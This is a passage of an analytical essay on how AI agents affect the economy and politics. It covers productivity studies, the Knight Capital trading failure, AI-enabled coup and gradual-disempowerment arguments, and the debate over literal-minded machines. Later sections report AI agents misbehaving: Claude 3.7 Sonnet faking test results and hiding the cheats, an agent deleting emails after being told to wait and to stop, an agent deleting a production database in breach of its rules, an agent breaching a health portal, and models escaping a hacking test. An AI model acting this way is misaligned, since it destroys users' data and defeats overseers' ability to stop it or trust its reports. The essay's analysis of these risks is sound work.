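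They estimate that AI's output is a very poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. In the earlier example of the planning office, which needs both drafting and inspections to issue a permit, their estimate changes the exponent from −1 to −3. Doubling the drafting would then raise the number of permits by 21 per cent, and unlimited drafting by only 26 per cent.

The gains shrank again when the software reached its users. Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications rose, sharply in two of the four, but their total use in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them; the data don't show which.

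The study does not cover software that firms write for their own use, which is probably where a lot of AI-written code goes. Each release may also contain more than it used to. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about Anthropic's report that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because finished work could have increased far less.

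The two studies also bear on whether Patel is right to blame missing abilities. Demirer and colleagues found that the timing of the effects matched major model launches, as he would expect. At the company with the target, the share of AI-authored pull requests rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but He and colleagues found no clear sign that AI users gained more than other developers after that release or two others. They could easily have missed an effect, because few developers were still working without AI by then. Better models seem to have led developers to delegate more of their code, but the benefit to each developer also depended on months of practice.

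### Freelancers and call centres

Online freelancing is a sensible place to look for whether AI is displacing work, because clients can replace a freelancer with AI one job at a time, without reorganising a company. Clients also have to write a brief for a freelancer, so much of the specification AI needs already exists.

UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Siddiq and Zhang on nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers between 2021 and early 2026. More of the work has gone to cheaper and less experienced people. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI narrows the gap between what an expert and a beginner can produce, so clients have less reason to pay for experience. This is mediated impact, since a person still does each job, but an experienced freelancer can lose her income without any AI agent working alone.

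Freelancing as a whole does not seem to be disappearing. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers and found that 38 per cent freelanced, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. But Upwork makes its money from freelancing, and more people can look for freelance work without each of them getting more of it. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), a study from the payments company Ramp, points out that direct evidence from firms' accounts is still scarce.

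Call centres are an even better test of the argument about instructions, because many already give staff scripts and rules for passing on difficult calls. If writing instructions were the main obstacle, machines should have taken over this work early and quickly. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that worldwide call centre employment had fallen 5.3 per cent since its peak in December 2023, after more than ten years of growth. The fall started in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread, but the timing alone doesn't prove chatbots caused it.

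The decline has not reached everywhere. In the Philippines, one of the largest centres of the business, the industry association says that contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in November 2026. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call centre workers who changed jobs moved into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay. A loss of about one job in twenty over almost three years is a real change, but a slow one for work whose instructions are already written. Something other than the need for detailed instructions must therefore be keeping much of the remaining work from being handed over.

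### Permission to act without approval

Firms may be holding back work because they don't trust agents to act alone. In surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, the share of firms that let agents change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August. Customers or staff are using live systems, so a mistake takes effect at once.

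The figure combines firms that already allow this with firms that only intend to, so it can't show how many agents were working unsupervised. Firms that answer a technology site's surveys are also probably keener on AI than most. The fall of 19 points in a month may mean that firms changed their minds or that different firms answered. If 100 firms answered each month, chance alone could produce a gap of about 13 points, so the fall would be fairly convincing if the surveys were large but much less so if they were small.

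What firms say about permission may also differ from what they do. At the software company in He and colleagues' study, reviewers ran out of time, automated reviewers took over, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically. It had not decided to let AI code through unread when it set its target. Permission can therefore grow through many small decisions without anyone choosing it as a policy. An outside authority can withdraw it much more abruptly, as California did when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways.

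### Which obstacles would better goal inference remove?

The obstacles to handing over work fall into roughly four groups: missing specification, errors, liability and rules, and organisational habit. Agents that were better at working out what people want would greatly reduce some of these obstacles but barely affect others.

An agent that could find and interpret existing records would help most when instructions are incomplete. The details that make a laboratory's slides or a twelve-year-old program hard to work with are often recorded somewhere, so such an agent would need much less explanation. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* describes a working paper in which Gregor Schubert found that firms that invested heavily in remote work during the pandemic are adopting AI faster. One reason could be that remote staff write down what office workers tell each other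 in person, so an agent has more to read. Or these firms may be quicker to adopt anything new. But no agent can infer a fact that nobody recorded or a decision that nobody has made.

Inferring what users want would prevent only some errors, such as an agent producing a file in the wrong format because it didn't realize its user wanted a spreadsheet. Epic's sepsis tool had a clear goal and still missed two-thirds of the cases, and reviewers at the software company had to look for faults in code whose purpose everyone understood.

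Liability and rules would barely change. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices among the things that stop doctors from leaving decisions to ChatGPT. A system that always interpreted a doctor's requests correctly would still need a regulator's approval if it counted as a medical device, and the doctor would still be responsible for any harm its errors caused. Regulators might relax the rules for better systems, but they would want evidence about patients' outcomes, which takes time to collect.

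The need for detailed instructions may partly explain why habits are slow to change. In He and colleagues' study, most of the gain came with accumulated use, at a company that wanted its developers to use AI and paid for it. The developers were presumably learning, among other things, how to explain a task to an AI, and an agent that needed less explanation would shorten that stage. People would still have to decide who should review three times as many changes, and which changes could go through unread. Demirer and colleagues' figures suggest that these later stages now limit output more than writing code does.

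Competition could change firms' habits faster than it changes the rules they work under. A new firm has no old procedures to change, so it can organise its work around agents from the start, and its rivals may have to follow. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that the boldest adopters set the pace, at least in trades like software that anyone can enter. In medicine, a new clinic still needs the same licences as an established hospital, however willing it is to use AI.

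## Can AI that only follows instructions still change the economy and politics?

Even if firms and regulators never let AI choose its own tasks, the need for instructions would keep a system's own effect small only if people were involved closely enough to notice a problem and stop it in time. In 2012, the staff of an American broker could not do this with ordinary trading software that had no ability to infer anything.

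### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight Capital, based in Jersey City, handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed on American exchanges. One of its programs, SMARS, took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, an error in SMARS cost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence of events:

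1. SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's whole order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. Nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop when it should.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one, and no one checked.
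4. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling shares for customers whose orders were already complete.

SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, which is about 19,000 trades per order and nearly 1,500 per second. By the time Knight stopped it, the company held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $10 million for each minute the fault had lasted.

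In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that would halt trading. SMARS kept sending orders while staff looked for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

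SMARS fits the first half of the argument about instructions well, because it needed complete instructions and failed badly when one server had the wrong ones. Its effect was still large because it traded much faster than anyone could find the fault. A clerk phoning in each trade from the same faulty instructions would have made a few dozen before someone questioned them.

The damage to the wider economy was limited. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them, so some investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones. Most of the money Knight lost presumably went to the other parties in its trades. Failures like this are also preventable. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have averted this one. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) described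 as its first enforcement of a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

But a firm has to think of the right check in advance. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking what else could send out mistaken orders.

### When does a tool's effect become its own?

Knight's customers decided on 212 trades. If SMARS had made only those trades, its impact would have been mediated by their decisions. But it also made millions of extra trades that nobody had decided on, so the effects of those trades were independent, even though the software had no aims of its own and was following its code.

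The number of people a system affects doesn't determine which kind of impact it has. If a million people watch a television advertisement, they all see what somebody approved. But if a bank gives an AI system one instruction to process a thousand loan applications, the system makes a thousand separate decisions, perhaps without anyone reviewing any of them. The bank chose the system and the general policy, so part of the impact is still mediated. The more each applicant's result depends on details the bank never considered, the less sense it makes to say that the bank decided it.

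In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) conclude that "tool" is now the wrong word for certain AI systems. They propose treating these systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. Their examples are systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and trade shares with very little human involvement. They compare these systems to companies, which the law treats as actors because of what they do, and don't claim that the systems are conscious or should count as persons.

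The comparison with a company has a weakness, because an AI system owns nothing it could use to pay damages. Calling the system an actor could also make it easier for a bank to avoid blame for unfairly refusing an applicant. But calling it a tool doesn't reduce the effect on an applicant who is turned down by a system that nobody supervises.

### Power grids and water supplies

A blackout is harder to undo than Knight's mistake, which the firm could trade its way out of at a financial loss. In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that the use of AI in American critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, transport and communications, and they expect it to gradually replace staff. That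 would leave fewer chances for people to step in during a failure or return to the old way of working.

Their precedent is utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. AI adds a circular dependence, because it needs electricity, water and telecommunications to run. If a grid relied on AI in a distant data centre, a power or network failure could cut the grid off from the AI meant to help repair it.

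*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent are brittle in cascading failures, in which one breakdown causes the next. For example, a power grid's records may include hundreds of storms that brought down a single line but none that brought down six while the phone network was also failing. The paper recommends strict limits on what AI may do by itself in such settings.

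Brittleness is a reason to expect small effects from AI if operators respond to it by keeping AI in an advisory role, where an engineer can ignore a bad suggestion. Much of the AI now entering infrastructure monitors equipment, predicts faults or advises staff, so this safeguard is still common. If operators hand over control anyway, to save money or because the system has worked well for years, its brittleness could turn an unusual storm into a regional blackout.

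### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a clear example of AI affecting politics through the people who use it. Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements (Deck, 2026). About 90 per cent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, mainly because campaigns had spent only about $60,000 that year.

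Known spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose quickly during the autumn. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) published *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Ten days later, Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported that the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 advertisements, an average of about $620,000 each. Some of the rise may be due to researchers finding advertisements they had missed earlier.

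This money paid for showing the advertisements to voters, and people decided which ones to run and where. The AI's independent impact was therefore close to zero, however many voters saw its work. The spending doesn't show whether the advertisements changed any votes. Campaigns would probably have spent much of the same money on conventional advertisements without AI, so AI only made some material cheaper or possible at all. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 per cent of the AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI, so viewers often had no way to tell. Franz and Ridout's article attributes the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws.

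Chatbots can also affect an election without any campaign being involved, by answering voters' questions. For example, a chatbot might give a voter who asks where to vote the address of a polling station that has closed. This error is closer to independent impact because no person chose the answer, although the voter asked the question and could have checked the answer elsewhere.

The voter's request is also very simple, so the need for detailed instructions doesn't protect against such a mistake. A chatbot can repeat the mistake to everyone who asks the same question, so it can mislead more people than a mistaken clerk at a county office.

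### Would obedient machines help a leader seize power?

An obedient machine could be more dangerous in politics than one that sometimes refused, because the person giving it orders has less need to persuade other people to carry them out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate.

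One of their examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public uproar, and Nixon left office less than ten months later. If obedient machines had held these posts, the dismissal would have gone through without any resignations.

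Davidson and his co-authors argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace such people with systems loyal to one person. They don't expect this to happen by default, since there will be pressure to make military and government systems obey the law. But leaders stand to gain from systems loyal to them, and a war or other emergency can weaken scrutiny. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when the law, its orders and ordinary ethics conflict.

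In one scenario, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots follow some illegal orders. This gap in their instructions could decide whether a coup succeeds. A leader might not need to replace the whole army with robots, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

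The scenario requires AI far beyond what existed when the scenario was written, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Until then, the need for detailed instructions is a real protection. A leader whose robots needed separate orders for every street corner would also need officers to write those orders, and the officers could refuse. AI that was better at inferring its users' goals would gradually remove this protection, though it would also be more useful to everyone else.

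AI's obedience may also be hard to guarantee. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that a leader who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily have people control it at the same time. If the systems had other goals, the leader would have made it very easy for them to take over. Davidson and colleagues accept that in some coups of this kind, the AI might later seize power from the leader. Although that risk might deter a careful leader, it shouldn't reassure anyone else.

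One proposal is to build AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Another is for governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to take power. These proposals would change whose instructions AI obeys and what it does when instructions conflict, without requiring it to be less obedient in general.

### Can a government do without officials?

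The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI will free rulers from relying on their officials. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argue that the idea that leaders will soon command millions of obedient AI agents misunderstands what officials do.

Much of an official's work is choosing between goals that can't be measured on the same scale. The Work Projects Administration, which created public jobs in the United States during the Depression, had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against stimulating the economy. A language model will answer if asked how to balance such goals, but nobody can score its answer as right or wrong, so there is no general way to train it to do better.

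Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI would give rulers an accurate picture of their country. Senior Chinese officials have judged provinces by measures such as economic growth, and junior officials have responded by manipulating the figures. If leaders relied on reports from a language model instead, their subordinates could slant the documents it reads. Repression makes the problem worse because people who hide their opinions leave little data for training a system to predict unrest.

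Unusual cases are a further difficulty. An official can reconsider what a policy was for when a situation arises that the people who wrote it didn't foresee, but a system trained to do well on average may apply the usual answer with misplaced confidence. Farrell and Shalizi still expect AI to be useful in government, perhaps automating some processes completely. They think it is very good at translating between the jargons of different armed services, for example, and at connecting records scattered across many offices. Their "hesitant bet" is that it will be harder to control than either its supporters hope or its critics fear.

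The need for people to choose between goals is the limit most likely to last, because AI cannot infer a government's priorities if the government has not settled them. AI's weakness on unusual cases could shrink as models improve, since it depends on how developers train them.

None of this rules out the danger Davidson and his co-authors describe. Farrell and Shalizi give good reasons to think a government run by machines would make bad decisions, but a ruler can govern badly and stay in power. They recall that exaggerated harvest figures under Mao led the central authorities to take crops that people needed, and more than 30 million starved. Mao remained China's leader until his death in 1976, about 15 years after the famine. A coup also requires much less of AI than running a welfare system, because it needs only enough force in the right places for a short time.

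### How people could lose influence without a coup

People could also lose power gradually even if every AI system followed its instructions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People have some explicit influence through how they vote and what they buy. They also have influence because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This second kind is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

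They describe how it could disappear:

1. Competition pushes firms to replace staff with AI. Firms that insist on close human oversight become slower and more expensive than their rivals.
2. Less of the economy's income goes to workers, so firms have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. In the United States, pay has made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.
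3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits. They then depend less on citizens, and have less reason to educate them or listen to them.
4. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

Kulveit and his co-authors write that this can happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". A firm's agent might reduce costs as the owner asked, and a ministry's agent might process claims as the minister asked. Citizens could come to matter less even though neither the owner nor the minister decided that they should. Making each system better at following its instructions would therefore not solve the problem.

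Their main comparison is with rentier states, countries whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. Such governments need less from their citizens and can become less accountable to them. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so their government has always depended on them, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors fear that governments could stop needing their citizens.

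The need for detailed instructions would slow this process, because a firm that needs people to specify and check AI's work has to keep paying them. But it wouldn't protect everyone equally. If twenty people writing instructions can replace a thousand clerks, only those twenty keep their bargaining power. Slow adoption by firms would also give people more time to respond.

The main dispute is whether they would respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out political conflict and organised resistance. Jedlička thinks a society is unlikely to head for disaster without serious opposition, because people have repeatedly changed the course of new technologies. California's ban on Waymo's cars on its freeways is a small recent example of an authority pushing back.

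Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that a remedy in one place can weaken people's position in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would have money but would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is a reason to doubt one remedy, but it does not show that all of them would fail. Jedlička's alternative is not especially reassuring either, since it includes the possibility of major social conflict, perhaps set off merely by the expectation of very powerful AI.

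The disagreement is about events that have not happened, so present evidence can't settle it. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest tracking early signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A lasting fall in workers' share of income would be another sign, although cheaper imports or weaker trade unions could also cause one.

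## Does misreading instructions make a machine harmless?

Knight Capital's trading software had no understanding of what the firm's customers wanted. Some writers still argue that a machine that misreads people can't endanger society as a whole. They consider working out what someone means to be part of intelligence, so they think a machine too literal to do it would also be too limited to do much else.

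### The case that a literal machine is too stupid to be dangerous

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known version of this argument in 2018. *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, considers stories in which a powerful AI causes a disaster by following people's instructions too literally. For example, an AI floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, or puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, because it was told to make people happy.

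Pinker called these stories "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that knows how to rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. He regarded interpreting a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to include it in a highly intelligent machine.

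Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, had already criticized the same stories in more detail. He imagined the programmers telling the AI that they had not meant the drip and that a design error must have led it to this plan. He argued that a capable AI would know that its reasoning could go wrong and that its makers' protests were evidence of a mistake, yet the story requires it to reply "I don't care". Loosemore thought this was a contradiction, because the AI would be treating a conclusion as beyond question while knowing that it was unreliable.

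He blamed the assumption on designs that reason from explicit logical statements. A system more like a brain would weigh many loose constraints at once, so one badly worded goal could not override everything else it had learned about people.

Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, accepted much of this, although he had previously argued for the other side. Before anyone asked an AI to make humanity happy, it would have to pass many easier tests, such as putting a red block on a green one or writing a sonnet and defending its first line. These tests also require understanding what the programmer means. An AI that misunderstood happiness so badly would probably have written a sonnet when asked to move a block, and its developers would have noticed.

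This argument is convincing for a system that misunderstands nearly everything, but a brittle system can pass every test and then fail on a case unlike any of them. A system also doesn't need general intelligence to have a large effect if people have already given it the power to act. Knight's software could trade on the New York Stock Exchange without outwitting anyone. Pinker's point about testing applies better to that case, because a simple second check, which Knight did not make, would have prevented the loss.

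### Understanding a wish without acting on it

The standard reply to Pinker and Loosemore builds on a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. The user is in a wheelchair and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so he sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

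If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He could rule that out too, but he also cares about her health and state of mind, and he would sacrifice the family dog for her but not another person. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the genie granting it shares all the user's standards for judging the result. The user would hardly need to tell such a genie anything.

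The Outcome Pump has no intelligence, so Pinker could answer that a machine able to understand "get my mother out" would not blow her up. Rob Bensinger responded to this kind of objection in 2013 by arguing that the genie may know what its user meant and not care. Programmers have to give an AI its goals before it is clever enough to explain what they should have written. It might later understand their mistake perfectly, but this would not by itself change its goals.

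People can also understand a wish without acting on it. A phone salesman on commission may know which cheap model a customer wants and still steer her towards an expensive one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states the general principle that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

Pinker relies on much the same distinction when he argues that a clever AI would have no reason to want power. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he repeats that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If that is true, a clever AI might also not want to do what its owner meant, so his argument about motives weakens his argument about misunderstanding.

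Loosemore's contradiction also disappears if the AI treats its makers' protests as evidence about what they want, not about its own goal. It could then admit that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still pursue the same goal. However, this assumes that the AI has a fixed goal separate from its understanding of the world. The brain-like system Loosemore had in mind would not have one, and it is unclear whether language models do.

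### What language models changed

By 2023, a language model could easily explain why an explosion is a bad way to rescue someone. That October, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this was better news than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had acknowledged. They had treated writing down what people value as a very hard part of the problem, and a model that could judge outcomes roughly as people do seemed to provide much of what was needed.

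Other critics point out that a language model's behaviour comes from training, not from a goal written as a formula, and that developers can use the model's understanding in that training. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against written principles, and training then makes it more likely to give the answers it judged better. The model's understanding of a principle therefore helps to shape its behaviour, which the story of the indifferent genie leaves out.

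In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that a superintelligence could not understand or predict human values. The essay's point was about how much information an AI's goals must contain. On this reading, an AI's good answers to ethical questions are not evidence against his argument, because he expected a capable AI to give them.

Sotala partly changed his mind in 2015, when he learned that fairly simple programs could pick up complicated concepts as a side effect of other tasks. He still thought that an AI could do harm merely by being indifferent to something people care about. But he was no longer confident that even careful developers would probably fail to teach it to care.

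He also warned that good behaviour can hide different motives. An acquaintance of his with very little emotional empathy had believed until late in life that people cried as a tactic to win sympathy, yet was socially successful and even charming. An AI could similarly behave well in tests because it had learned what its testers reward.

There is some evidence of this gap in real systems. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When asked for a program that passed certain tests, it sometimes wrote one that simply returned the tests' expected answers. Users reported that it also hid some of these cheats in other files, which suggests it could tell they wanted something else. The model is old, but METR has found similar deception in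 newer agents.

Pinker was therefore right that capable systems would learn to interpret requests. Language models do not always act on what they understand, but training turns much of that understanding into useful behaviour, so the indifferent genie is a poor description of most of what they do. In November 2026 Pinker signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that, by the company's own account, could escape human control. The statement criticises the company's conduct, so his signature doesn't show that he has abandoned his argument.

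### Three failures and how much damage each can do

Suppose a woman in London tells an agent, "Get me to Leeds by nine tomorrow, as cheaply as you can." It could fail her in three ways:

- **Misunderstanding:** It books a coach to the village of Leeds in Kent.
- **Pursuing something else:** It knows she wants the lowest fare, but its training rewarded answers that looked complete. It books the first train it finds and tells her it compared them all.
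- **Overstepping:** It finds the right train and gets a cheap ticket by claiming that she is a child.

An agent that seldom misreads instructions may do more harm in total than one that often does, because people trust it with more work. An agent that misreads most requests will soon have no users, so its effect stays small, much as Pinker's argument implies. If an agent misreads one request in five, its owner might give it ten jobs a week and catch the two or so mistakes. If it misreads one in a thousand, a company might give it 100,000 jobs a week without checking them, and about 100 mistakes would get through.

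Better goal inference would prevent many misunderstandings, but an agent that understands what its user wants could still pursue a different goal. This might be harder to detect, since such an agent can also predict what will satisfy her. The possible damage then grows with the agent's ability.

Overstepping also becomes more serious as agents improve, because they can find more ways to reach a goal. An agent that can only search timetables has no way to lie about a passenger's age, but it gains one when it can fill in forms and pay for tickets. Better inference helps only if the agent also respects the limits it has inferred. For both failures, a more capable system can have a larger effect, contrary to what the argument about literal machines suggests.

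### An inbox, a database and a health portal

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs work on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to delete or archive. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Over three minutes, her messages went from asking what was going on to "STOP OPENCLAW". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

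Yue blamed the size of her inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary apparently left out her instruction to wait. If so, the agent was working without an instruction that its own software had removed, which fits the AM-Bench results, in which agents usually broke rules they hadn't been given. The lost instruction doesn't fully explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop. It may not have processed those messages until it had finished what it was doing.

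Yue had tested the agent first, as Pinker assumes people would, but this didn't prevent the incident. The agent had worked well on a practice inbox that was too small to trigger compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, though she thought she might have missed one.

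On 24 April a different agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder said that the agent also deleted the backups (Crane, 2026, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The deletion took nine seconds. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, and some of PocketOS's customers effectively had to stop trading (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*).

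Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, says the agent found an access key on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion command. Railway's system accepted the key and carried out the command as it would have for a person. According to Gadget Review's *‘I Violated Every Principle’*, when Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy and had not checked. On that account, the agent misunderstood what the command would do. It also broke its rules, which forbade destructive commands without the user's approval.

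In *Bad Vibes*, Alvim (2026) objects that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard, and that Crane was trying to shift the blame for his company's own decisions. The first point is a good reason to be careful with the agent's explanation, since a model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not that was the cause. But Railway's account of the command doesn't depend on the confession. The second point is compatible with the agent having an independent effect, since people can be responsible for giving an agent too much access without having decided on the deletion.

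Another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that an agent asked to analyse a connection error instead deleted the database, along with its stored data, and set up an empty one. The programmer Herb Sutter says in *Poll* that he regularly hears of agents deleting live data or acting when explicitly told not to. Such reports show that these failures happen in ordinary use, but not how often, because people rarely post about agents that leave their data intact.

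In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent may have misunderstood what its task allowed, or it may have recognized that the portal was off limits and breached it anyway. In either case, the people affected had no part in instructing it, so they could not have protected themselves by writing better instructions.

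### Measuring how much an agent behaves like a genie

Most tests of agents record only whether they finish a task, so an agent that books the right flight by breaking into the airline's system would pass. In July 2026, Schneier and Raghavan proposed the Genie coefficient, which would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality.

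Two kinds of failure, which can occur in the same task, take their names from legend. A *Dionysus* failure follows the words of a request but produces something the user never intended, as when Dionysus granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A *golem* failure achieves what the user wanted but harms other people or things in the process. If someone asks an agent to save money on a phone plan, cancelling the plan would be a Dionysus failure, while tricking a stranger into paying the bill would be a golem failure.

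The standard is what a reasonable person would have understood the request to mean, so people have to judge the results. Cases in which an outsider tricks the agent don't count, and neither do ordinary mistakes, such as supplying second-quarter figures when the user asked for the third quarter's.

Schneier and Raghavan describe how a test could work, though they don't give a formula. Each task would contain a tempting option that meets the literal request but that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. Testers could also give the same request in several situations that call for different actions. They would run each model in harnesses that allow different amounts of freedom, to see which restrictions work.

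The test would score Dionysus and golem failures separately and together, rate agents by their worst behaviour, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. The weighting can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two agents each run 1,000 errands. The first fails 20 times, costing $10 each time, and the second fails once, costing $50,000. The second fails on only 0.1 per cent of errands, compared with 2 per cent for the first, but it causes an average of $50 of harm per errand, compared with 20 cents. The test would also have to record how much work each agent finished, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

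The two categories roughly match misunderstanding and overstepping. An agent pursuing some other goal fits less well, because Schneier and Raghavan assume that the AI is trying to comply. But they also suggest counting how often a coding agent fakes its tests, which would include some of these cases if testers could detect them.

Human judges would sometimes disagree about what is reasonable, as InstructGPT's raters did about good answers, though they might agree more readily that an agent shouldn't defraud a stranger. The testing could also be dangerous. A commenter on the essay pointed out that OpenAI's models had just escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Tests designed to tempt agents into misbehaving would need very secure containment.

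Schneier and Raghavan also want to use the coefficient to assign blame. A user would answer for the plain meaning of a request, and the AI would be at fault if it departed from that meaning. Another commenter objected that a company which builds a bridge from weak steel can't excuse itself by saying it never meant the bridge to fall. This objection is strong because some person or company would still have to pay for the damage, though the coefficient might help a court decide whether that should be the developer or the user.

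### Do people withdraw access after an incident?

All of these effects were independent, by the definition used so far, if nobody chose the particular action. Yue had asked the agent to wait, and Crane did not decide to delete his customers' records. But the effects were small relative to the whole economy, and Railway recovered the PocketOS data within days. The incidents are better evidence that AI can act without a person's decision than that its independent impact is already large.

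Such mistakes could still reduce AI's impact if people responded by taking access away. Some have, as with the California ban on Waymo's freeway driving, and surveys suggest that firms have become less willing to let agents change live systems without review. Crane, however, kept his company on Railway and, according to Tom's Hardware, offered to help improve its tools.

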